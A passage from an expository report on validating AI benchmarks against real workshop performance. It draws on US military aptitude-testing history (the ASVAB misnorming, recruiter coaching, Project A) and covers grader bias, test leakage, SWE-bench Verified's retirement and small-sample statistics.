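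Anyone who had validated the aptitude tests against the old grades would have found, correctly, that good readers got the best grades, and the Navy would have picked good readers to maintain its guns. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of the written format, because the practical tests also changed the teaching. The students who later got the best grades had done well in what was effectively a different course.

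### Written tests that predict written tests

The JPM Project allows a cleaner comparison because the same soldiers took both written and hands-on tests. The ASVAB predicted the written scores better than the hands-on ones in all 13 jobs. If neither kind of test had an advantage, a result this one-sided would occur only about once in 8,000 times.

The ASVAB and the job knowledge tests were both multiple-choice, so both rewarded reading and skill at choosing among listed answers. Mechanics don't get a list of possible causes when they diagnose a broken engine. To the extent that skill at choosing among answers raises both scores, the correlation between them is spurious.

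Other explanations probably account for some of the difference. Hands-on scores usually contain more random error, which lowers their correlations with other tests, though the effect may be small. With the reliabilities that the Council used for machinist's mates, .85 for the written test and .72 for the hands-on test, an aptitude test that correlated .40 with hands-on scores would correlate about .43 with equally valid written scores. The hands-on tests also required physical skills, such as steady shooting, that the ASVAB doesn't measure. The written tests might therefore correlate more highly with the ASVAB only because they left those skills out, which is deficiency.

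The psychologist John Hunter went further, and argued that knowing how to do a job and being able to do it are much the same. If he was right, a written test is a good measure of performance and there is little contamination to explain. He estimated correlations as high as .80 between job knowledge and samples of actual work, but only after large statistical corrections, which the Council says depend on strong assumptions. The Council's own corrected figure for machinist's mates was .55.

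The best evidence that the written tests rewarded something extra comes from the Marine riflemen. Verbal, quantitative and technical ability predicted their written scores about equally well, with verbal ability very slightly ahead. The three differed more on the hands-on test, where technical ability was the best predictor. Random error can't easily explain this, because it would weaken all three correlations in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The change in order is much like the one at the gunner's mates' school, and here the riflemen had the same training whichever test they were taking.

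In all nine Army jobs, a written test of what soldiers had learned in training also correlated more highly with the written test of job knowledge than with hands-on performance. The correlations were .63 and .37 for vehicle mechanics, and .64 and .23 for tank crewmen. But two written tests on the same job share content as well as format, and these data can't separate the effects of content and format. To do that, researchers would have to test the same content in written and hands-on form.

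How much format matters probably depends on the task. In an earlier report, also in *The Real Test Bias*, Frederiksen (1981) concludes from other studies that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills but does matter in complex problem-solving tasks. Fault diagnosis is clearly a task of this kind.

### How much a shared format can add

An invented example gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose that scores on the written benchmark for the mechanics' adviser depend on diagnostic ability and on skill with the written format. The *loading* of a score on each of these factors is its correlation with that factor. The benchmark loads .7 on ability and .4 on format. The army's criterion is a written exercise, which loads .3 on ability and .5 on format. If the two factors are independent of each other, and the scores have nothing else in common, their correlation is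 the sum of the products of the loadings:

*r* = (.7 × .3) + (.4 × .5) = .21 + .20 = .41

Format therefore accounts for .20, almost half, of a respectable validity coefficient of .41. If the criterion were a practical exercise with the same loading on ability and none on format, the coefficient would be .21.

The damage is worse when the army has to choose between tests. Suppose a rival benchmark uses simulated repairs and loads .8 on ability and 0 on format.

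| Benchmark | Correlation with written criterion | Correlation with practical criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written (.7 ability, .4 format) | .41 | .21 |
| Simulated repairs (.8 ability, no format) | .24 | .24 |

The written benchmark is the poorer measure of ability and ranks second in predicting the practical criterion, but it easily ranks first in predicting the written one. Correcting for unreliability wouldn't fix this. Skill with a format is stable, so the correction counts it as genuine performance and increases the part of the correlation that comes from it along with the rest.

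In practice the army wouldn't know the loadings, and it can't work them out from one correlation. A coefficient of .41 could also arise with no format effect, if the criterion loaded .59 on ability. The army needs a second criterion that covers the same faults in another format. If the benchmark predicted the written exercise much better than the practical one, and the two were about equally reliable, format would be the likely explanation.

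### Model graders

An army with thousands of pieces of advice to grade will be tempted to use another language model as the grader, but such graders can favour answers like their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 could often distinguish their own text from other writers'. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the grader's own.

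A grader that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues examined this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were right. When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its wrong answer to a right one.

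Mistakes that a grader shares with an adviser can, on their own, badly distort the adviser's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers each name the true fault in 75 of 100 cases. The grader has no answer key, so it makes its own diagnosis, which is wrong in 20 cases, and marks an adviser right if the adviser's diagnosis matches its own.

- **The related adviser** comes from the same company as the grader. It is also wrong in 10 of the grader's 20 bad cases, and in 6 of those it names the same wrong fault. The grader accepts 65 of its correct answers and those 6 wrong ones, for a score of 71.
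- **The unrelated adviser** is wrong in only 5 of the grader's bad cases, and names the same wrong fault once. The grader accepts 60 correct answers and 1 wrong one, for a score of 61.

The advisers are equally good, but the related one scores ten points higher. If the supplier used the same grader to mark the benchmark, the related adviser will have had an advantage there too, and the benchmark will seem to predict the field results.

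The obvious remedy is to give the grader the right answer. When the army has planted the fault itself, it knows the cause, so the grader only has to check whether the adviser named it. This works less well for questions with no single answer, such as whether the adviser suggested a sensible order of checks. The army could use several graders from different companies for those questions. This should reduce any preference for one company's models, but it won't remove all the shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies.

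Senior mechanics should therefore regrade a random sample of the advice. The army should compare their marks with the model's separately for each adviser, because overall agreement can be misleading. If the model marks every adviser five points too high, the correlation with the benchmark doesn't change, but if it marks just one adviser ten points too high, the error may reverse the ranking.

### Raters who know the name or the score

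Knowing the benchmark score can bias human graders. If senior mechanics know that an adviser scored 90 percent, they may grade it more generously when its advice is vague. The benchmark then influences the grades it is supposed to predict. Suppose that knowing the score accounts for a fifth of the variation in grades, and that the score is unrelated to the quality of the advice. Scores and grades would still correlate at √.20 = .45, which is higher than the .40 in the National Research Council's illustration.

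The standard remedy is *blinding*, which means keeping the information from anyone it could sway. The Army Air Forces concealed test scores in their wartime pilot experiment. The mechanics' army could remove the advisers' names, put all the advice into one template, mix in some written by human experts and present everything in random order. Blinding is easier with an AI system than with a pilot because the system's advice leaves a lasting record, and Thorndike points out that people can score such a record at leisure and repeat the scoring. If the original graders knew which adviser was which, the army can give the same records to graders who don't.

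Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, because a grader who has used an adviser for a month may recognise its style. The army can check by asking graders to guess which adviser wrote each answer. If the blinding works, graders choosing among four advisers should be right about a quarter of the time, and a much higher rate would mean that it had failed. But disguising the answers more heavily can make the measure deficient. If one adviser's strength is a clear wiring diagram, for example, a template that strips out diagrams leaves that strength unmeasured.

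The army also can't hide from a mechanic that he is using an adviser, but it can withhold the adviser's name and benchmark score. The person who inspects the truck afterwards can be told nothing about the adviser, not even whether the mechanic used one.

More detailed rating forms are a weaker safeguard. All the services in the JPM Project developed rating scales that described the behaviour expected at each level, partly to limit the effect of raters' personal liking for the people they rated. The ratings still matched hands-on scores less closely than written tests did.

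### Easier work for the better-scoring model

Workshops don't assign jobs at random. A foreman might trust a low-scoring adviser only with simple faults such as flat batteries, or might keep the hard faults for his best mechanics and give the high-scoring adviser routine ones. Suppose that two advisers are equally good, and that mechanics using either of them solve 90 percent of easy faults and 50 percent of hard ones. If the high scorer gets 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones, its success rate is 82 percent. If the low scorer gets 40 easy faults and 60 hard ones, its rate is 66 percent. The benchmark seems to have predicted this 16-point difference, but the difference comes entirely from how the foreman assigned the jobs. Giving the hardest faults to the high scorer would cause the opposite error, and could make a good benchmark look worthless.

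Random assignment breaks the link between benchmark score and fault difficulty only on average, so in a small trial one adviser can still get harder faults than another. If half of all faults are hard and each adviser gets 30 at random, a gap of four hard faults between them would be ordinary. The army can prevent this by sorting the faults into easy and hard first, then randomising within each group. It may also have to accept some exceptions to random assignment, since a responsible foreman won't use an adviser of doubtful reliability for brake repairs on a truck about to go on the road. Adjusting the results for difficulty afterwards is the usual substitute for randomising, but it can account only for differences that someone recorded.

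The mechanics can also contaminate the results. Thorndike describes a similar difficulty in radar bombing, where accuracy depended on the bombardier, the radar observer, the navigator and the pilot. When a crew always flew together, nobody could tell whose skill the score reflected. Rotating men between crews turned the influence of the others into random error, which a larger sample can average out. The army could likewise rotate its mechanics between advisers, but a mechanic may learn a useful trick from one adviser and still use it with the next.

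### One benchmark as the criterion for another

The easiest way to "validate" a benchmark is to correlate it with another benchmark. This repeats the JPM Project's comparison of written tests with written tests, but two benchmarks can have even more in common. Both may be multiple-choice, use the same model as grader, or draw their questions from the same repair manuals. Leaked questions can also raise a model's score on both. A high correlation could therefore reflect diagnostic ability, skill with the format or familiarity with the manuals.

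The remedy is to measure performance by a method that doesn't resemble the test. Such a measure is useful for more than validation, as the National Defense Research Committee's psychologists found when the Army Air Forces asked them to improve the controls of the gunsight on the B-29 bomber. Accuracy in aerial gunnery was so hard to measure that the choice among the many proposals depended on opinion. The psychologists attached pens to the controls and recorded on a moving strip of paper how gunners tracked an artificial target. They found that whenever a gunner pressed the trigger, the sight jerked by 10 or even 20 mils, which is 10 to 20 metres at a range of a kilometre. If they had counted hits instead, they would have attributed that error to the gunner.

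A practical trial also has contaminants, such as worn tools or an observer who drops hints. If they are unrelated to the benchmark score, they do less harm than a shared format, because they act as random error and make the benchmark look less predictive than it is. An army deciding whether to trust a supplier's figure can tolerate underestimating the benchmark more easily than overestimating it.

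## Checking the test for scale errors, coaching and leaked items

Faults in the test can spoil a validity study as easily as faults in the performance measure. Before the study starts, a given score has to mean the same thing on every edition of the test, everyone has to take the test under the same conditions, and nobody can have seen the questions beforehand. AI benchmarks can fail in the same ways as the ASVAB did between 1976 and 1980, when a given score meant different things on different editions, some people had seen questions beforehand, and testing conditions may also have varied.

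### How a raw score becomes a percentile

A *raw score*, the number of questions someone answers correctly, means little by itself because one edition of a test may be harder than another. Test designers therefore use *norms*. *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980) describes these as conversion tables that relate raw scores to a known population. For the AFQT, this population was the about 11.7 million men serving in the US forces on 31 December 1944. A percentile score of 30 was supposed to mean the same standing among those men whichever edition a recruit took.

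Because researchers can't give each new edition to the men of 1944, they give the new test and an old one to the same people, half in one order and half in the other, so that practice doesn't favour either test. They then match scores that have the same rank, a method called *equipercentile equating*. For example, if a fifth of the group gets 35 or fewer right on the new test, and a fifth is at or below the 23rd percentile on the old one, a raw score of 35 converts to the 23rd percentile.

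This only works if people take both tests properly. If they have too little time on the new test, their raw scores will be too low, and the table will convert low raw scores to high percentiles. Later applicants who get the full time will then look better than they are.

### What went wrong with the ASVAB

The Department of Defense wanted one test for all the services by September 1975. The Navy objected that there would be no time to validate it first, but got only a short delay. According to Fischl and colleagues, researchers collected the norming data in October 1975 and analysed them under severe time pressure, and the new editions, Forms 6 and 7, were in use on 1 January 1976.

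A common reference test had linked earlier editions of the AFQT to the 1944 population. This time the researchers used scores from the services' own test batteries, with one reference test for applicants and another for recruits. The final samples were small, with 530 people for Form 6 and 460 for Form 7. Army researchers later noticed odd statistical relationships between some subtests, which could have arisen if test administrators had cut the time short. It is unclear which of these problems caused most of the error in the scale.

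Boyer (1981), in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, prints the old and corrected conversions side by side. Some of them are:

| Raw score | Old percentile | Corrected percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 13 | 11 |
| 31 | 30 | 17 |
| 35 | 42 | 23 |
| 40 | 54 | 33 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 60 | 92 | 84 |
| 70 | 99 | 99 |

The error was largest around the cut-off scores, where it mattered most. The Navy's cut-off was the 17th percentile for applicants with a high school diploma and the 31st for those without one. An applicant without a diploma needed 32 correct answers on the old scale and 39 on the corrected one.

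### Why it took four years to correct

The services sorted applicants into five categories by percentile, from I at the top to V, which the law barred from enlisting. The first sign of a problem came within months, in April 1976, when the committee in charge of the test noticed that Categories I and II had grown. Its members considered whether the norms were wrong or applicants had obtained the questions.

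That July, analysts working for the Marine Corps concluded that the scale inflated scores across its whole range. The committee corrected mainly the top of the scale, because the services' figures showed no increase in Categories III and IV. But those figures were based on the same scale. If it inflated scores throughout, it would have placed men who belonged in Category IV in III and men who belonged in V in IV, so the number in Category IV could easily have stayed level or fallen.

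The new table was a compromise between conflicting analyses. One memorandum from the negotiations listed scores that "would probably be acceptable to Army policy maker", which raises the suspicion that the Army wanted to protect its supply of recruits. An Army official on the committee flatly denied this, and the committee didn't adopt those scores. (Fischl and colleagues were current and former members of the committee and wrote their history in about a week, so theirs isn't an independent account.)

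Marine drill instructors had evidence that didn't depend on the test's scale. According to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, the latest recruits had the best scores ever, but the instructors found them "slow, really slow". General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of recruit training, took the problem to Bill Sims, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that worked for the Navy and Marine Corps. The instructors had only an impression, but Sims found that low scorers' percentiles were indeed 15 to 17 points too high.

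The suspicion of cheating delayed the correction. When researchers gave applicants the ASVAB and an older AFQT, the ASVAB looked too easy. The same result would have appeared if the applicants had already seen the ASVAB's questions but not the older test's. The Department of Defense therefore commissioned a study of high school students, who were unlikely to have seen either test. By the spring of 1980, studies of recruits, applicants and students had all confirmed the error.

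The department took more care with the next edition. Maier and Grafton (1981) report in *Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX* that the department gave the new test to three separate groups instead of the usual one. The three scales agreed closely between the 10th and 30th percentiles, where the services made most of their decisions. The new edition came into use on 1 October 1980.

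### What became of the people it let in

CNA says the services had by then recruited about 360,000 people whose correct scores would have made them ineligible. Another estimate is about 250,000, and the total depends on the entry standards applied. *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) cites an estimate that the traditional standards would have excluded 25.6 percent of male recruits in those years, and 41 percent of Black male recruits. Maier and Grafton report that the department had put about 6 percent of recruits in Category IV, when the correct figure was about 30 percent.

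Boyer followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977. By the corrected scale, 1,581 of them should have been turned away. After 33 months, only 89 of those 1,581 were still serving, had finished a course of job training (an "A-school") and had reached the expected pay grade. Men without a diploma made up 72 percent of the wrongly admitted group but only 25 percent of the rest, so it is fairer to compare men with the same schooling:

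| Schooling | Correct score | Men | Still serving | Finished A-school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diploma | Eligible | 7,371 | 79% | 57% |
| Diploma | Ineligible | 390 | 75% | 19% |
| No diploma | Eligible | 2,771 | 55% | 29% |
| No diploma | Ineligible | 1,144 | 51% | 14% |

Among men with the same schooling, the wrongly admitted were almost as likely to stay as the others. The difference was four points, much of which could be due to chance, whereas having a diploma made a difference of 24 points. The gap in training is much larger but harder to interpret, because the percentages include men who never attended an A-school. The services used ASVAB scores to decide who was eligible for which job, so some of the gap may reflect whom the Navy sent to school rather than who could pass.

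Surprisingly, 26 of the 87 men in Category V, the lowest scorers, succeeded on all three measures, compared with 63 of the other 1,494 ineligible men. Boyer warns that the group is small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 30 percent and 4 percent. Bad records might explain it. In Boyer's conversion table, a raw score of 23 or less fell in Category V on both scales, so the correction shouldn't have moved anyone into that category. Yet it raised the number of men there from 13 to 87. For most of these men, the raw score and the percentile on file must have disagreed, and some of the raw scores were probably wrong.

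### What the accident shows about validity

The misnorming let researchers observe people whom the test would normally have excluded. This almost never happens unless the services lower their standards on purpose, as they did in Project 100,000 in the 1960s. Boyer's results suggest that the men below the cutoff did worse on average, but that many were adequate sailors, judged by whether they stayed in the Navy.

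A wrong conversion table changes people's percentiles but not their order, so the rank correlation between ASVAB scores and later performance would be practically the same on either scale. The error therefore isn't evidence that the ASVAB failed to predict performance. It affected the cut-off, and so the number of people admitted and what the department told Congress about their quality.

Boyer's comparison can't give a good estimate of the test's validity either. Staying in the Navy and earning promotion don't measure how well someone does a job. The 1,581 men may also have been better than most of those the error let in, because the Navy had tightened its own screening in April 1977, before they joined.

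### Recruiters who gave away the answers

The suspicion of cheating was also correct. In May 1979 the Army began to investigate recruiters who had coached applicants with unauthorised test material. *Recruiting Management in the Armed Services* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the Army matched about 177,000 enlisted people to some 5,770 recruiters and looked for recruiters whose enlistees had irregular score patterns. This initially identified up to 759 suspects. Investigators then took sworn statements from the enlistees and confronted the recruiters. Sims had separately devised a way for the Marine Corps to identify recruiters who cheated.

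Maier and Grafton looked for irregular scores on the new edition by predicting each applicant's raw score from his score on an older test. They removed anyone whose actual score was more than two standard errors from the prediction. By their figures, someone who scored 30 on the older test should have scored about 46 on the new one, and a score above 73 would have been suspicious. Removal is weak evidence against an individual, because the rule removed 139 of 2,620 applicants and would have removed about 120 by chance alone.

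Suspiciously high scores are much stronger evidence of coaching when they cluster around one recruiter. If about 2 percent of honest applicants score that high, a recruiter with 30 enlistees should have at most one. Five would occur by chance for about one such recruiter in 1,900. Among 5,770 honest recruiters, that would still happen to about three, so the sworn statements were necessary.

The Army relieved 393 people of their duties, 263 of them for unauthorised coaching, but had reinstated about 83 of the 393 by July 1980. Its recruiting staff thought the investigation had probably found between 40 and 70 percent of the suspects. The Army also reported that about 90 percent of coached applicants would have qualified without coaching. GAO doubted the reassuring conclusions generally, and this one is particularly doubtful because the Army reached it in November 1979, when the scale was still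 wrong and the minimum score was far too easy to reach.

In a later GAO survey, most respondents blamed recruiters' malpractice on difficult quotas. AI suppliers have a similar incentive when customers choose systems by benchmark score.

### Why advance knowledge weakens a test

A test covers only a sample of what it is meant to measure. The Navy uses the 35 words on a vocabulary test to estimate how many other words a recruit knows. If a recruiter teaches him those 35 words, his score rises with little change in his vocabulary.

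If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and only the cut-off would be wrong, as with the misnorming. Usually, though, only some people get the answers. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and correlates .40 with job performance. If a random half of the candidates receive answers worth 20 points, the standard deviation rises to about 14, and the added variation is unrelated to job performance. The correlation therefore falls to .40 / √2 = .28. It falls further if recruiters mainly coach the weakest candidates.

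Ordinary preparation does less harm. An *OMB Support Statement* for a US military study of test-preparation books cites research by Powers and Rock (1998) on commercial SAT courses. Even with 40 hours of classes plus homework, students gained only three or four more correct answers on a 60-question mathematics test.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

An AI model can learn test answers by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and many benchmarks are online. Suppose the mechanics' adviser can solve 70 percent of unfamiliar faults and has memorised the answers to 150 of the benchmark's 500 questions. It would score 79 percent and beat a rival that could solve 75 percent but had memorised nothing.

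The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The model changes the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure in announcements of new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

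One reason was faulty marking. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026) reports that the tests for 35.5 percent of the audited tasks required particular function names that the instructions didn't mention, and the tests for 18.8 percent checked for unrelated features.

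The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, not the 59.4 percent that some news reports, including one in The Decoder, give for the whole benchmark. That is still serious, because if all 82 rejected every solution that followed only the instructions, a perfect programmer would score 84 percent, not much above the best model. To score much higher, a model would have to guess the missing details or remember them. Such a ceiling would also make good models hard to tell apart.

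The other reason was leakage. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from three companies, could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It also points out that OpenAI might benefit from discrediting a benchmark on which its rivals do well. But one of the three models was OpenAI's, and the research group Epoch AI also calls the benchmark "flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

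### Looking for leaked items

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. This finds exact copies but can miss translations, paraphrases and discussions of the answer. Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the training data.

Anyone with access to a model can check it for leaked questions, for example by giving it the first half of a question and asking for the rest. If it reproduces an obscure passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on it. Failure to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI compares leakage to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, which gives them an unfair advantage even if they don't learn the answers by heart.

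A third method is to write new questions and see whether the score falls. If the adviser gets 90 percent on the 500 published questions and 78 percent on 200 new ones, sampling error could account for about 6 points of the difference, but not all 12. But the new questions might be harder. The army could check by giving both sets to mechanics who had seen neither. If the mechanics also scored 12 points lower on the new set, leakage probably wasn't the cause.

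This problem makes one widely quoted comparison hard to interpret. Whale Alert reports that models that scored about 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23 percent on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Leakage may explain some of the drop, but SWE-bench Pro uses different software projects, and its tasks may be harder.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leakage, and OpenAI is building non-public tests for this reason. But secrecy is hard to maintain if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. Even without seeing the questions, a developer who can submit many versions of a model can learn from the scores which changes help on that test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Auditors could find the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could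 read them.

The other approach is to replace the questions regularly, so that old ones are no longer in use by the time they reach the training data. Each new edition then needs norming, as each edition of the AFQT did. In 1979, the ASVAB committee tried to stay ahead of cheating by hurriedly assembling two new editions from parts of unused tests, and an initial study found that one of them needed its own conversion table.

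An army could link two editions of a benchmark by running the same older systems on both. If the systems averaged 80 percent on the old edition and 74 percent on the new one, the army might lower a cut-off of 85 percent to about 79. It should use systems whose training ended before the old edition came out. Otherwise, some of the six-point gap might come from old items that leaked into their training data, and the new cut-off would be too low.

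### Format, repeated runs and changed set-ups

A supplier can raise a system's score without any leaked questions, for example by training it on thousands of practice questions in the benchmark's format. Such preparation has modest effects for people, but an AI system can do far more of it than any student. A search for leaked items won't detect this training, but changing the format might, for instance by asking for a diagnosis without listing the possible answers.

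Another way to raise the score is to run the test many times and report the best result. If the adviser's score averages 87 percent and varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 90 percent. Allowing several attempts at each question raises the score much more. A system that solves 60 percent of faults on the first attempt would solve 94 percent within three, if its attempts were independent. The benchmark's answer key shows which attempt is right, but a mechanic in the workshop might have to replace three parts to find out.

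Test conditions also affect scores. The Numerical Operations subtest of the ASVAB gave people three minutes for 50 sums, so an administrator who stopped the test 15 seconds late gave them 8 percent more time. The subtest had repeatedly upset the calibration when Maier and Hiatt (1986) examined how it inflated AFQT scores.

Tests of AI systems have more conditions to control, including the wording of the prompt, the time limit and the *scaffold*, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Shifts to SWE-bench Pro*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, reports that one model got 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold and 69 percent without. That gap is twice what the best models had gained in six months. Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after may not be comparable.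 It also uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved 400 of those 484 would score 83 percent, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 80 to 83 percent.

Which of these set-ups is right depends on how the adviser will be used. For the mechanics' army, it is the one its workshops will have, which the supplier has no particular reason to use. The army should therefore run the benchmark itself, on version 3 of the adviser, with the tools and time a mechanic would have and one attempt at each question.

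## Designing the validation study

The army now has a benchmark it can run itself and a way to measure results in the workshop. It still has to decide when to take each measurement, what to count as a single case, and how to try out the adviser without putting anyone at risk.

### Project A did it both ways

Project A, the US Army's part of the JPM Project, began in 1982 and included both a concurrent and a predictive study. Besides the ASVAB, the researchers tried new tests of spatial ability, reaction and coordination, as well as questionnaires about temperament and interests.

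Campbell and Zook (1991), in *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*, explain how they chose 19 of the Army's more than 250 entry-level jobs to study. The budget limited the number, because each extra job meant fewer soldiers in all the others. The researchers picked mostly large or critical jobs that together required the full range of ASVAB aptitudes. To check that they hadn't missed a major type of work, they had 25 judges sort 111 job descriptions by similarity, and then replaced two of their choices. The original list covered only 5 percent of the Army's jobs but 44 percent of its recruits.

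| | Concurrent study | Longitudinal (predictive) study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers joined | July 1983 to June 1984 | August 1986 to November 1987 |
| Took the new tests | 1985, after 18 to 24 months' service | Within two days of arrival |
| Job performance measured | In the same two-day session | 1988–89, and again in 1991–92 |
| Jobs | 19 | 21 |
| Took the new tests (number) | About 9,500 | 49,397 |
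| Complete records, jobs with hands-on tests | 4,039 | 3,163 |

The concurrent study was partly a trial run. It showed which tests were promising, and the researchers revised them before giving them to recruits. But it couldn't show how the tests would work on recruits, because everyone in it had already spent at least a year and a half in the Army.

The longitudinal study could show that, but it took six years from the first test to the last performance measure, and most of the soldiers dropped out of the sample. Of 2,241 vehicle mechanics who took the tests on arrival, 1,175 had results from the end of training. *Building and Retaining the Career Force* (Campbell and Zook, 1994) reports that only 406 mechanics had complete test and job performance records in their first tour. The job could also change during the study. The Army was replacing its M60 tanks with the M1, so the researchers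 had to write a complete new set of performance measures for M1 crews.

The concurrent and longitudinal designs mostly agreed. In their 1994 report, Campbell and Zook compared the validity coefficients from the two studies and found that they correlated .962. The largest difference was for the temperament questionnaire, whose correlation with effort and leadership was .33 in the concurrent study but .20 in the longitudinal one. New recruits seem to have been more eager to give answers that made them look good. The researchers also suspected that effort and leadership depended slightly more on ability in the later group, so the timing of the questionnaire may not explain the whole difference. A difference this large may also be unusual, since *Personality Test Validation Research*, a meta-analysis with a simulation, finds that using present employees instead of applicants generally has little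 effect on the validity of personality tests.

For the ASVAB, the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies were predictive for that test. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996) point out in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting* that even the concurrent study took its ASVAB scores from soldiers' records, and the soldiers had earned those scores before enlisting.

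### Which design suits an AI system

Unlike a recruit, a fixed version of an AI model doesn't gain experience on the job or try to impress the Army in its first two days. If the army that employs the mechanics runs the benchmark on version 3 of the adviser after a year in the workshops, the score should be about the same as at the start. A concurrent study therefore has less of a disadvantage with AI systems than with people, as long as the supplier hasn't changed the model in the meantime.

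The main remaining advantage of a predictive study is that the army commits to a benchmark, set-up and analysis before it sees the field results. Afterwards, someone can nearly always find a benchmark, prompt or set of task weights that would have "predicted" them. The army can get much of this protection in a concurrent study too, by writing down the same choices in advance. But a concurrent study of systems in use will miss the systems that workshops tried and abandoned, and the army can't fix that so easily.

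Speed probably matters more for AI than it did for the Army. The developer of SWE-bench Verified withdrew its support for the benchmark 18 months after publication, and a six-year study would report on systems that nobody still used. A reasonable plan is to copy Project A on a shorter timetable. A concurrent study of the advisers already in use would weed out poor benchmarks, and a predictive study of new advisers would then run for a few months.

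### What counts as one case

The army can correlate benchmark scores with field results across several kinds of unit, and each answers a different question.

| Unit | Question | Example (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Does the benchmark rank different systems correctly? | Ten advisers, each with a score and a workshop success rate |
| Versions | Does a higher score after an update mean better work? | Versions 1, 2 and 3 of one adviser |
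| Tasks | Does a system fail at the same things in the test and in the field? | One adviser's results on 30 types of fault |
| Sites | Do the results hold in other workshops? | Success rates in 36 workshops |
| Users | Who benefits? | Novices and experienced mechanics |

If ten advisers each diagnose 100 faults, the army has 1,000 diagnoses but only ten cases for deciding whether the benchmark ranks advisers correctly.

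Ten cases are very few. To find the 95 percent range for a correlation *r* from *n* independent cases, statisticians first convert it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). A correlation of .60 gives *z* = .693. With ten models the standard error is .378, so *z* could plausibly lie anywhere from −.048 to 1.434. Converted back, the correlation has a range of about −.05 to .89. With 100 independent models, the range would be about .46 to .71.

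A small study is also likely to miss a relationship that exists. If the true correlation is .60, a study of ten models has only about a 45 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. The army would need about 20 models for an 80 percent chance, or 47 if the true correlation is .40. Psychology studies have long had the same problem. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) cites surveys of a leading psychology journal in which the average study had a 46 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and only 37 percent two decades later.

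These calculations assume that the models are unrelated, and most aren't. A *model family* is a group of models that one developer has built to a similar design and usually on much the same data, often in several sizes. Suppose that the army finds 24 advisers in six families of four, and that two members of a family correlate .7 with each other both on the benchmark and in the workshop. A rough formula for the equivalent number of unrelated advisers is

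24 / (1 + 3 × .7 × .7) = 9.7

where 3 is the number of relatives each adviser has. The 24 advisers would therefore be worth about ten, and the range for a correlation of .60 would again include zero.

### Testing the prediction on a family left out

With so few cases, a formula can fit the data very well and still fail to predict new results. If the army combines *k* useless benchmarks to predict the results of *n* advisers, the best-fitting equation will on average "explain" *k* / (*n* − 1) of the variation. With five useless benchmarks, that is 5/9, or 56 percent, for ten advisers, but only half a percent for 1,000 soldiers. Picking the best of many benchmarks has a similar effect. If the army tries 20 useless benchmarks that are unrelated to each other, at least one has a 64 percent chance of correlating with the results of ten advisers by more than .63 in either direction.

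*Cross-validation* guards against this by fitting the equation to some cases and testing it on others. The equation usually predicts the new cases less well than the ones it was fitted to, a drop called *shrinkage*. Researchers have traditionally split one sample into two halves, but Carretta and Ree warn that both halves still come from a single draw. They prefer to fit the equation to the whole sample and estimate the shrinkage with a formula.

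Neither method copes with model families. A random split would put one adviser in the first half and its near-twin in the second, and the equation could succeed by recognising the family. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* avoids this with a procedure called leave-one-family-out cross-validation. It covers 23 models from six families, and asks whether their scores on tests of common sense predict their results on eight other language tasks. (These tasks aren't field work, so the study is useful here mainly for its method.) The researchers fitted an equation to five families, used it to predict every model in the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. They then calculated

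*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

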